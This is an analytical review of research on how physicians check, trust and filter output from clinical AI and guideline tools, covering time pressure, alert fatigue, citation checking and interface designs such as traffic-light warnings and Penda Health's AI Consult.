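Ratings by physicians can't replace an audit. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. The main results cover 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities rated. Its lead was largest on the authority of its sources, where the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 38.8 percentage points.

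But the physicians in this main analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. They may have judged verifiability by the guidelines named in the text, or by how well informed the answer sounded. They also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify. Weighted kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.09 for that question and 0.23 to 0.38 for the others. A separate group who saw the citations gave similar ratings. However, the median comparison took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to open references after reading two answers and rating them on five scales.

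OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, which may have favoured its product, although the physicians didn't know which system had written each answer. The ratings are reasonable evidence of what doctors prefer to read, but they don't show whether the references support the answers.

### Do clinicians open the sources?

The physicians using CORA had to read the citations, but clinicians on a ward can choose not to. Clicks in other kinds of tools give some idea of how often people check citations when they don't have to.

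Ostapyk, Askin and colleagues (2026), in *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches*, tracked 344 reference lists that librarians in Winnipeg had sent to healthcare staff on request. Recipients clicked at least one link in 56 percent of the lists, and more than 20 links in only 3 percent. Lists with more links to journal papers were less likely to get any clicks.

The lists included abstracts where available, so some recipients probably learned what they needed without opening a paper. Recipients also got only a list from the librarian, whereas an AI tool puts its references below an answer that seems to settle the question. I expect this makes people less likely to click the references, although a doctor about to give a drug has a stronger reason to check than someone updating a policy.

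Another study, *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, counted clicks while doctors summarised complex patient records. The doctors opened 252 links to source notes in 87 reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. This average varied widely by patient, from 0.9 to 5.8. The doctors probably clicked some links to learn more about the patient rather than to check the software.

A rough calculation shows why the rate matters. In 25 of the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician found no supporting citation. Suppose doctors on a ward judge citations equally well but look at them for only half of the answers. They would then notice a lack of support in about a quarter of such cases:

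$$0.5 \times \frac{25}{48} \approx 0.26$$

A better interface may lead clinicians to check the source more often. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) let 46 clinicians click on any sentence of a record summary to see the matching sentence in the original note. The clinicians rated the interface's usability 86 out of 100 on average, and one said it saved scrolling through the whole note. The paper doesn't report how many sentences they clicked or whether they caught any errors. Two of its three authors work for the company Abstractive Health.

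The same interface could also make checking seem less necessary than it is. The software uses embeddings to find the closest sentence in the note and labels the match "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. A high score mostly shows that two sentences are about the same thing, so "stop aspirin before surgery" could well be verified against "continue aspirin before surgery". A doctor who trusted the label would have no reason to check the note.

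### What is left to check in each design

The table compares what a careful doctor must do with each of three kinds of output. It assumes that code checks the quotations and extracted lines against the stored guideline.

| Question | Answer with references | Answer with quotations | Extracted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source real? | Open each reference | Code has checked | Code has checked |
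| Does the source support the answer? | Find the passage and compare | Compare each claim with its quotation | No written answer to compare |
| Does the text apply to this patient? | Read the passage in context | Open the section if the quotation is too short | Read each line with its heading |
| Is anything missing? | Search the guideline | Search the guideline | Search the guideline |

A tool that uses line selection avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues found, because the model writes no claims that could go further than the quotation. But the doctor then has to turn the text into a decision alone. A doctor who misreads a line about GTN has no written answer on the screen that might reveal the mistake. There is also no confidently worded wrong answer that could lead them to abandon a right one, as there was for the physicians using CORA.

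Clinicians can find it harder to judge whether the text applies from a quotation than from a longer extract. A model could state the first-hour blood pressure target and quote the line it comes from. The quotation would fully support the claim but omit the condition about aortic dissection in the line above. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fully supported claim isn't necessarily correct, complete or safe.

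Where the doctor works matters too. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions. Searches from the US scored better on alignment with management guidelines. The study was small and exploratory, and its authors rated the answers themselves. But a doctor in Nairobi could open every reference, find that each supports the answer, and still have advice that assumes drugs or tests the hospital doesn't stock. A tool restricted to the hospital's own guidelines avoids most of this problem.

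None of the three designs shows the doctor what is missing. Extraction with a generous prompt leaves out less, but the doctor has to read more.

However, the difference in reading is smaller than it looks. An average answer from Claude Opus 5 has about 115 words of claims and 140 words of quotations, while GPT-5 mini's claims and quotations total about 165 words. In *SafeLLM*, line selection averaged 109 words on the UCLH guidelines and 223 on NICE with the models compared earlier. The comparison is loose because the questions and guidelines were different, but it suggests that answers with quotations save reading mainly for doctors who skip the quotations, while doctors using an extraction tool have to read at least some of the guideline to get an answer.

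## What do time pressure and workload do to the review?

A doctor who uses an extraction tool still has to read some of the guideline, usually on a busy ward. The doctor may have little time for this decision, or several other tasks to keep track of. They may also have seen so much irrelevant output from the tool in past weeks that they no longer expect to find much in it. Each of these conditions can occur without the others and would weaken filtering in a different way, though people often call them all "pressure".

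A doctor with too little time reads only part of the answer. If the starting rate for GTN is near the top and a contraindication is near the bottom, they may see the rate and stop. A doctor with several tasks may read every line but forget the patient details they need to judge it. A phone call halfway through can be enough to make them forget that the patient has kidney disease, and then a line about kidney disease doesn't help. After twenty answers in which the last few lines didn't matter, skimming those lines is a reasonable habit, and the doctor will probably keep doing it even when they have more time.

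### How long does an answer take to read?

*SafeLLM* reports the average length of its answers, so we can estimate how long they take to read. We assume a doctor reads 200 words a minute. At 250 words a minute, the reading times below would be a fifth shorter. The last column shows how much of each answer the doctor would read in 15 seconds, which is how long specialists in the trial in western China spent on the chatbot's report.

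| Answer | Words | Time to read in full | Share read in 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, UCLH guidelines | 45 | 14 s | 100% |
| Line selection, UCLH guidelines | 109 | 33 s | 46% |
| Line selection with GPT-5-mini, NICE guidelines | 441 | 132 s | 11% |

In the UCLH test, doctors took about 30 seconds per question to find the answer by hand, and the chatbot took about 11 seconds to respond. If line selection takes as long, a doctor who reads all 109 words needs about 44 seconds, which is slower than searching by hand. At these speeds, the tool saves time only if its answer is shorter than about 60 words.

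But the 30 seconds is an average over three questions on the same guideline. A doctor with only one question would need 30 to 90 seconds to search by hand, and the break-even length would be about 60 to 260 words. The 441-word answers are longer than that, but they come from the much longer NICE guidelines, which would also take longer to search by hand.

We can use the same numbers to estimate how many of the relevant lines a hurried doctor sees. Suppose the doctor starts at the top, reads v words a second and stops after t seconds, and the relevant lines are spread evenly through an answer of W words. If there isn't time to finish, the share of relevant lines that the doctor reaches is

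$$u = \frac{v \, t}{W}$$

The UCLH recalls are 0.94 for line selection and 0.83 for copying, so line selection gives the higher end-to-end recall only if the doctor reads at least 96 of its 109 words, which takes 29 seconds. A doctor with less time would do better with the shorter, copied answer. On the NICE guidelines with DeepSeek-V3, the doctor would need about 65 seconds for line selection to give the higher recall.

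In practice, doctors jump between headings and look for a number followed by "mg", so they can find a dose in much less time than the formula suggests. But skimming works best for something the doctor is already looking for. It is much less likely to turn up a contraindication they didn't know about, and helping doctors notice those was the main reason for showing the extra lines.

### Ten seconds per image

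Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI and with and without a time limit. The experts had ten seconds, shown on a countdown, for half of the 20 images in each round. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test.

The experts gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent each. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is plus or minus 4 percentage points, so the results are compatible with the countdown raising the rate from 7 to 11 percent.

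The countdown did seem to make these errors larger. When experts switched to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they didn't test the difference for significance. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each average comes from 19 widely scattered estimates. By a rough calculation, a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

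Their result on reliance is firmer. They measured how far each expert moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{own}|}{|\text{final} - \text{AI}| + |\text{final} - \text{own}|}$$

An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw an AI estimate of 40 percent and settled on 30 percent would have a reliance score of 0.5, having moved halfway toward the AI's estimate. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017).

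The countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates worse, raising their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. People whose own judgment has become less reliable should give more weight to advice, provided the advice is good. Under the countdown, experts with the AI had an average error of 12.2 points, slightly better than unaided experts with no time limit. But the AI didn't help experts judge whether a sample was above or below 25 percent. It led them to correct 29 wrong answers and abandon 38 right ones.

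Earlier experiments found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation when short of time, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect varies with the task. One possible reason is that following advice is the quickest option only in some tasks. An expert with ten seconds can adopt the AI's percentage almost instantly, but a doctor with ten seconds and a list of guideline lines has no single answer to adopt. The doctor might take the first line that looks plausible, or ignore the list and prescribe from memory. A time limit could therefore lower a doctor's reliance on a guideline tool and still cause mistakes.

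A countdown is also an artificial kind of pressure. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases waiting, not by a time limit on each one. A doctor with a full list can spend an extra half minute on a difficult case and make up the time on others.

### Searching against the clock

van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, studied a task closer to looking up a guideline. They gave 16 clinical questions to 109 people in Australia, of whom 85 were final-year medical students, 16 were physicians and 8 were nurses. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement. Participants first answered from their own knowledge. They then answered the same questions using a search engine similar to PubMed, with a limit of 3, 6 or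 9 minutes per question.

After each search, participants rated whether they'd had enough time. The table groups their answers by that rating.

| Time pressure felt | Answers | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 580 | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 points |
| Medium | 475 | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 points |
| Low | 598 | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 points |

(The paper's abstract gives gains of 6 and 32 percent for high and low pressure, which don't match these figures.)

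When participants felt rushed, they benefited only about a third as much from searching. They corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned right answers more often. In the pathology experiment, by contrast, the countdown made no difference to how often experts abandoned a right answer. Searchers who felt rushed were also less confident, even when they were right.

The table probably overstates the effect of time itself. Participants gave their ratings at the end, and a difficult question can also make people feel rushed. Questions that later felt rushed had slightly lower scores even before the search, which suggests that some were harder. Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned the time limits at random, so comparing answers by time limit would have been a better test, but they report the results by how rushed people felt.

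Even the shortest limit, 3 minutes, is far longer than a doctor would spend reading output from a guideline tool, but participants had to do much more in that time. They had to think of search terms, choose among more than 700,000 research papers and read the ones they opened. A guideline tool does most of that for the doctor, and van der Vegt and colleagues argue that systems which return information instead of documents may suit busy clinicians better. Their results therefore partly support using such tools. But the doctor still has to read what the tool returns, and doing so quickly may be risky, since participants who read in a hurry sometimes ended with a worse answer than they started with.

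The study's protocol, *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, describes earlier psychological research showing that people short of time compare their options less thoroughly and base decisions on fewer facts. They also give more weight to negative facts, meaning those with bad consequences. If this holds for doctors, those in a hurry may give a clearly worded contraindication more weight than most other lines, provided they see it.

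### What hurried doctors leave out

An experiment with 34 Greek general practitioners suggests that doctors in a hurry don't skip parts of a guideline at random, so the harm may depend on which parts they skip as well as how much. In *The influence of time pressure on adherence to guidelines in primary care*, Tsiga, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2013) gave each doctor four written cases of viral airway infection, two with a time limit and two without. The doctors wrote down what they would ask, examine and advise, and two experts compared their answers with the national guidelines.

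Tsiga and colleagues set the time limit for each question by timing 12 other doctors and subtracting one standard deviation from their average time. If the times were roughly normally distributed, about five in six doctors would have wanted longer.

| Step in the guidelines | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to the lungs | 94% | 99% |
| Inspect the throat | 90% | 85% |
| Examine the nervous system | 82% | 41% |
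| Ask about impaired consciousness | 13% | 1% |
| Advise against smoking | 13% | 0% |

The doctors nearly always did the routine checks, with or without a time limit. With the limit, they were half as likely to examine the nervous system, which the guidelines recommend because meningitis can begin like an ordinary viral infection. They also asked an average of 1.2 of the recommended questions, compared with 1.8 without it. Tsiga and colleagues made about two dozen comparisons, so one or two of the smaller differences could easily be chance, but the fall in nervous-system examinations is too large for that.

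Doctors diagnosed 99 percent of cases correctly with or without the time limit. But none of the patients had meningitis, so skipping the check for it could not have caused a wrong diagnosis. A rare but dangerous condition would seldom show up in such a small test, and a hospital that tested its guideline tool on a few dozen typical patients could miss the same problem. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was missing, because their average confidence in the diagnosis fell from 86 to 63 percent.

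The doctors had no guideline to consult, so the experiment measured what they remembered to do. Some would surely have examined the nervous system if a line on the screen had reminded them. The software also moved on when time ran out, so they may have thought of some of the missing steps but not yet entered them. Still, the pattern is worrying for a tool whose output doctors have to filter. The extra lines in a long answer often cover unlikely complications and exceptions, which hurried doctors may be especially likely to skip.

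Some evidence from real clinics suggests similar effects. *Physicians under Pressure*, a study of antibiotic prescribing in England, found that general practitioners prescribed 6.4 percent more broad-spectrum antibiotics as the pressure on them increased. Guidelines usually reserve these drugs for cases where a narrower one won't work. The paper also cites research by Neprash and Barnett in which doctors' likelihood of prescribing opioids rose by 33 percent of the average rate as the workday went on, and by 17 percent when appointments were running late. These findings cover only what doctors prescribed, so we can't tell whether the changes came from reading less, thinking less or wanting to end the appointment sooner.

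### Interruptions and longer lists

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues found no increase in how often medical students followed bad advice when they were juggling several tasks. The students had 3 drugs to prescribe in the simple scenarios and 8 in the complex ones, with nearly three times as many facts to consider. In a third set, the software interrupted them while they were reading about a drug, and they had to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose before they could go on.

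With the faulty alerts, students missed the real prescribing error in 79 percent of simple scenarios, 79 percent of interrupted ones and 75 percent of complex ones. They left out a safe drug because of a false alert in 69, 59 and 64 percent, respectively. None of the differences between scenario types was statistically significant. Complexity also made little difference when the students had no alerts and missed only about half of the errors. This counts against the explanation that, with faulty alerts, students already missed too many errors in simple scenarios for the rate to rise much in harder ones.

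A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), examined how the students used the built-in drug reference. Those who opened it spent 34 percent of their time reading it in simple scenarios and 20 percent in complex ones. The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds when simple and 5 minutes 25 seconds when complex, so they spent roughly a minute reading in both cases:

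$$0.34 \times 165 \approx 56 \text{ s} \qquad\qquad 0.20 \times 325 \approx 65 \text{ s}$$

That is about 19 seconds per drug with 3 drugs and 8 seconds per drug with 8. This calculation is rough because it multiplies an average by a median, and the time figures include students who never opened the reference. But it suggests that people may set aside a fairly fixed amount of time for checking, so they spend less on each item when there are more items. A doctor reading a longer list of guideline lines may well do the same.

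The reduced checking did less harm than we might expect, because students opened the page for the drug with the error about as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones. They seem to have had some sense of which drugs were worth looking up. Doctors may also be able to choose which guideline lines to check, if the headings show clearly which ones deserve attention.

However, students often missed the error even after opening the page that would have revealed it. Of those who opened it, 35 percent still missed the error when they had no alerts, and 46 percent missed it with the faulty ones. The paper calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". These figures are the closest this research comes to measuring the chance that a reader uses a relevant line once it is in front of them. They imply a chance of 0.65 without alerts, well below the 0.85 and 0.95 in the earlier illustration of end-to-end recall.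 Doctors reading a few selected lines should do better, because a page about a drug is longer than most answers from a guideline tool, and the students had to work out for themselves that something on it ruled out the prescription.

The same paper describes another analysis of the experiment, in which students who missed errors reported a lower mental load than those who caught them. We would expect the opposite if they had missed errors because they were overwhelmed. More likely, catching the errors took effort that the students who missed them hadn't made. If so, giving doctors more time won't necessarily make them read more carefully. A tool that usually seems right gives them a reason to stop checking early even when nobody is rushing them. The students spent a smaller share of their time on the drug reference when the alerts were on, including when the alerts were correct.

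### Getting used to irrelevant output

Hospital software has long shown doctors alerts that are mostly irrelevant. Doctors override between 49 and 96 percent of them, according to a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", which could mean that doctors have too much to sort through at once, or that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, which included nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

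Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them (16 percent for those above the median and 27 percent for those below it). After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower chance of accepting any given reminder (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 40 percent). Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

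Part of the 30 percent is simple arithmetic. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Suppose clinicians act on a fixed number of reminders at each visit, however many appear. If the number shown rises from 3.2 to 4.2, the share accepted falls by 24 percent even though they do exactly as much as before:

$$1 - \frac{3.2}{4.2} \approx 0.24$$

The observed fall of 30 percent implies that clinicians acted on about 8 percent fewer reminders in total, and the confidence interval includes no change. So the main effect may be that clinicians have a limited capacity, much like the students who had a minute to read. This is still a problem for a tool that shows more lines, because taking in one line leaves less capacity for the others. If a doctor will take in only four lines of an answer, another relevant line helps only if it replaces an unnecessary one among those four.

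The same arithmetic affects a hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite to support the overload explanation. After the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, the share of alerts that pharmacists accepted rather than overrode doubled from 7 to 14 percent. It would also have doubled if the hospital had removed half of the alerts and the pharmacists had accepted the same ones as before. A better measure is how much people take in. In a trial of public health messages, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, the odds that recipients remembered a message fell by 41 percent for each extra message a week.

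Not all the evidence agrees. The review that reported the override rates found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the idea of overload. They think some unmeasured difference between patients may explain this. Their study compared clinicians without changing how many reminders anyone received, so such differences could also have affected its main result.

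They found no sign that workload mattered, measured by the number of patients and visits per year. Yearly totals are a poor measure of how busy a clinician's days are, because a clinician with more visits may work more days. The records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions. They also found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to new reminders. Of the six new reminders they could follow long enough, only the one for the flu vaccine had an early peak followed by a decline, and patients often get that vaccine elsewhere as the season goes on. Six reminders are too few to rule out that clinicians gradually stop responding.

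Unlike an alert, an answer from a guideline tool is something the doctor has asked for. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, a participant explained why they dismissed a reminder that appeared when they opened a patient's chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". An answer from a guideline tool serves the doctor's goal, so they are unlikely to dismiss all of it. But they may well dismiss the surplus lines as they would an alert, because they didn't ask for them.

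Extraction tools may also be unusually repetitive because they print stored text. A doctor who asks about diabetic ketoacidosis five times in a month may see identical lines each time. In the New York records, after clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88 percent of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52 percent after accepting it once. Most of these decisions were probably sensible, because the patient was the same and little had changed. A guideline tool, however, shows the same line for different patients. A doctor who has correctly skipped a warning about kidney disease for four patients will find it easy to skip it again for a fifth who has the disease.

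## Which designs help clinicians filter?

Doctors who have learned to skip a familiar line need a sign when that line matters. Training doesn't seem to be enough, as the physicians in Pakistan showed. Their trainers' next idea was to put a warning beside each recommendation.

### A traffic light for each answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases. They could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of each recommendation, and a traffic light based on that rating.

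The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planting errors in half of the cases had lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. If the two trials are comparable, the warnings recovered about half of that loss, though the interval runs from a tenth to nearly all of it. The physicians saw both kinds of warning together, so the effect of the light can't be separated from that of the reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy.

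According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100 percent, and orange in between. If the usual accuracy is 90 percent and the ratings are 100, 100 and 75, the average is about 92 and the light is orange, even though one model reported much lower confidence. Averaging limits the effect of a single unusual rating, but it can also hide an error that only one model detected.

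GPT-5.1 is both one of the three raters and the model under review. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. On a ward it would be rating its own mistakes, and would probably agree with them more often.

So the light will sometimes be green beside a wrong answer or red beside a right one. The abstract doesn't report how often this happened or how the physicians responded, although the researchers planned to analyse the effect by colour. The overall gain could include a loss on some cases, since a gain of 20 points on the altered cases and a loss of 5 on the others would also give an overall gain of about 7.5. A false green light could be particularly harmful, like the citations that seemed to support CORA's wrong answers.

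A red light is also more informative when errors are common. Suppose it comes on for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. In the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, 89 percent of such red lights would be justified. If a tool gives wrong answers only 5 percent of the time, the share is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.30$$

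Doctors would then find nothing wrong after most red lights, and might stop looking.

A guideline tool would also need a different rating. The three models might well give full marks to a verbatim line about GTN for heart failure because it is accurate, even if it doesn't apply to the patient. They would need the patient's details to rate whether it applies.

### Interrupting only for serious problems

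Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built its AI Consult tool to interrupt clinicians as little as possible (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The tool runs inside the clinics' medical record software. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks the record so far, using a prompt that summarises the relevant guidelines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety-critical problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

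Penda arrived at this design largely by watching other versions fail:

- Clinicians had to request feedback from the previous version, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits.
- A check made when the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan by then.
- Red alerts about missing history appeared too often, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs.
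- Without a green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way.
- The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

Penda then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16 percent less common among clinicians with the tool, and treatment errors were 13 percent less common. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

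The alerts achieved little by themselves. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3 percent less common with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who saw red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those whose alerts the software logged but didn't show. Penda then started coaching clinicians and telling them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. By the end, about 20 percent of visits with the tool had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40 percent without it. The later results therefore reflect the coaching and feedback as well as the tool.

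Some of the improvement may also be in documentation rather than care. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a physician rating the record might mistake a missing explanation for a missing step in care. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. Korom and colleagues' figures imply one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, so avoiding each error took roughly 47 extra minutes of clinicians' time (13.9 × 3.4). That may be worthwhile, since using the tool also prevented other kinds of error, but a busy clinic has to fit in the longer visits.

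The study also reports how often the lights were wrong, which the abstract of the ChatGPT trial does not. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last light for that part of the visit.

| Last light | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
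| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours helped identify errors in diagnoses and treatments, but a third of the treatments with a green light still had an error. For tests, the light didn't help. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, which would blur the differences between colours, so the light may be somewhat more useful than these results suggest. Even so, a clinician who didn't check items marked green would miss many errors.

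### Did patients do better?

A cluster-randomised trial of AI Consult began in Penda's clinics four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not.

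Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw percentages favoured the control group, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, a range that allows for a small benefit but not a large one.

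Experts again rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. So the improvement in clinicians' records is fairly consistent, but any benefit to patients over two weeks is too small for a trial of this size to detect. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and the trial couldn't have shown much about rare, serious harm.

A pop-up can make clinicians look at good advice without making them act on it. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of them and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6 percent.

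The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason so few clinicians fully followed it. The median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial didn't find the extra time seen in the earlier study. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

A guideline tool could use AI Consult's three levels, reserving the pop-up for contraindications and putting background advice behind a bell icon. But AI Consult reads the patient's record, and a tool that receives only a typed question can't determine whether a line about kidney disease should appear in a pop-up.

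### Letting the doctor answer first

AI Consult comments only after the clinician has written something down. This order might protect clinicians' own judgement, because a clinician who has already reached a view can compare it with the AI's advice.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order in which physicians and AI gave their opinions, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The other answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's analysis. In both groups, the AI also compared the two opinions and criticised each suggested diagnosis.

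Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when they went first, compared with 75 percent before any AI help. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This counts against making doctors commit to an answer first, but the AI scored 87 percent by itself, so moving towards its answer was usually a good idea. Committing first should help most when the AI is often wrong, and the result might have been reversed with errors planted in half of the cases. But committing first doesn't always protect doctors from bad advice. The physicians who tested CORA all answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

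Answering first also took longer, averaging 723 seconds per case among physicians who followed the instructions, against 631 when the AI answered first. Six of the 43 physicians assigned to answer first departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in only the case without their own answers, while everyone in the AI-first group followed it. Physicians didn't seem to dislike the slower order, since about 95 percent of both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they were volunteers in a one-hour session, and a doctor on a night shift has more reason to skip a step that adds a minute and a half.

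Another problem is that the model may repeat the doctor's diagnoses if it can see them. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the physician went first, and in 3 percent when the AI did. A doctor might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model received a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 for GPT-4o. The models also repeated many of the clinician's harmful suggestions, including about a third of those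 that reviewers thought could lead to death.

Telling the three tested models that the clinician was unsure restored their lost accuracy. Running each case 20 times and keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1 to 5.3 percent. However, the repeated runs require 20 times as much computation, and a majority rule can also discard good suggestions. A simpler option is to record the clinician's answer but keep it out of the prompt.

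Line selection prevents the model from inventing a line that agrees with the doctor, but the model can still choose one that does. If a doctor asks whether 10 mg an hour is the right starting rate for GTN, the tool could print the UCLH line that allows 1 to 10 mg an hour and leave out the line that recommends starting at 1 to 3 mg an hour.

A doctor who doesn't know a dose can only commit to a guess. The tool could instead have the doctor commit to facts about the patient, such as whether the patient has kidney disease, before it shows any lines. That would bring those facts to mind just before the doctor has to filter, but it would add time to every question, and these trials didn't test it.

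### Arranging the text

The clearest test of how presentation affects clinicians comes from lung cancer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 250 physicians in China write treatment strategies for nine cases each: three without help, three with retrieved references and three with a tool called MCE. MCE drew on the same knowledge base as the references, but presented treatment options with the conditions under which each was suitable and what to do if those conditions changed.

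Each strategy earned points for meeting requirements set by a panel of senior physicians. Scores averaged 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with references and 66.3 with MCE. MCE's advantage of 5.2 points over plain references (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 6.9) was largest for the treatment options and their conditions. This supports putting "suitable only if" conditions next to the treatments they qualify. But MCE also worked out which options to consider, so 5.2 points is an upper estimate of the benefit of layout alone. Several authors work for the company behind the tool.

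Physicians also left out much of what MCE could provide. An answer from MCE alone was shorter and scored 19.1 points higher than the average answer from physicians who used it on the same case. The physicians' average was about 78 percent of MCE's score. As in the trial by Wu and colleagues, the scores don't show how much physicians left out because they disagreed with it and how much they overlooked.

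Much less evidence supports other layout ideas. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), recommends that future trials use interfaces that make uncertainty visible and help clinicians verify the output. The meta-analysis found only three studies that measured time. On average, LLM help added 0.4 minutes, with an interval from 4.2 minutes saved to 5.0 minutes added.

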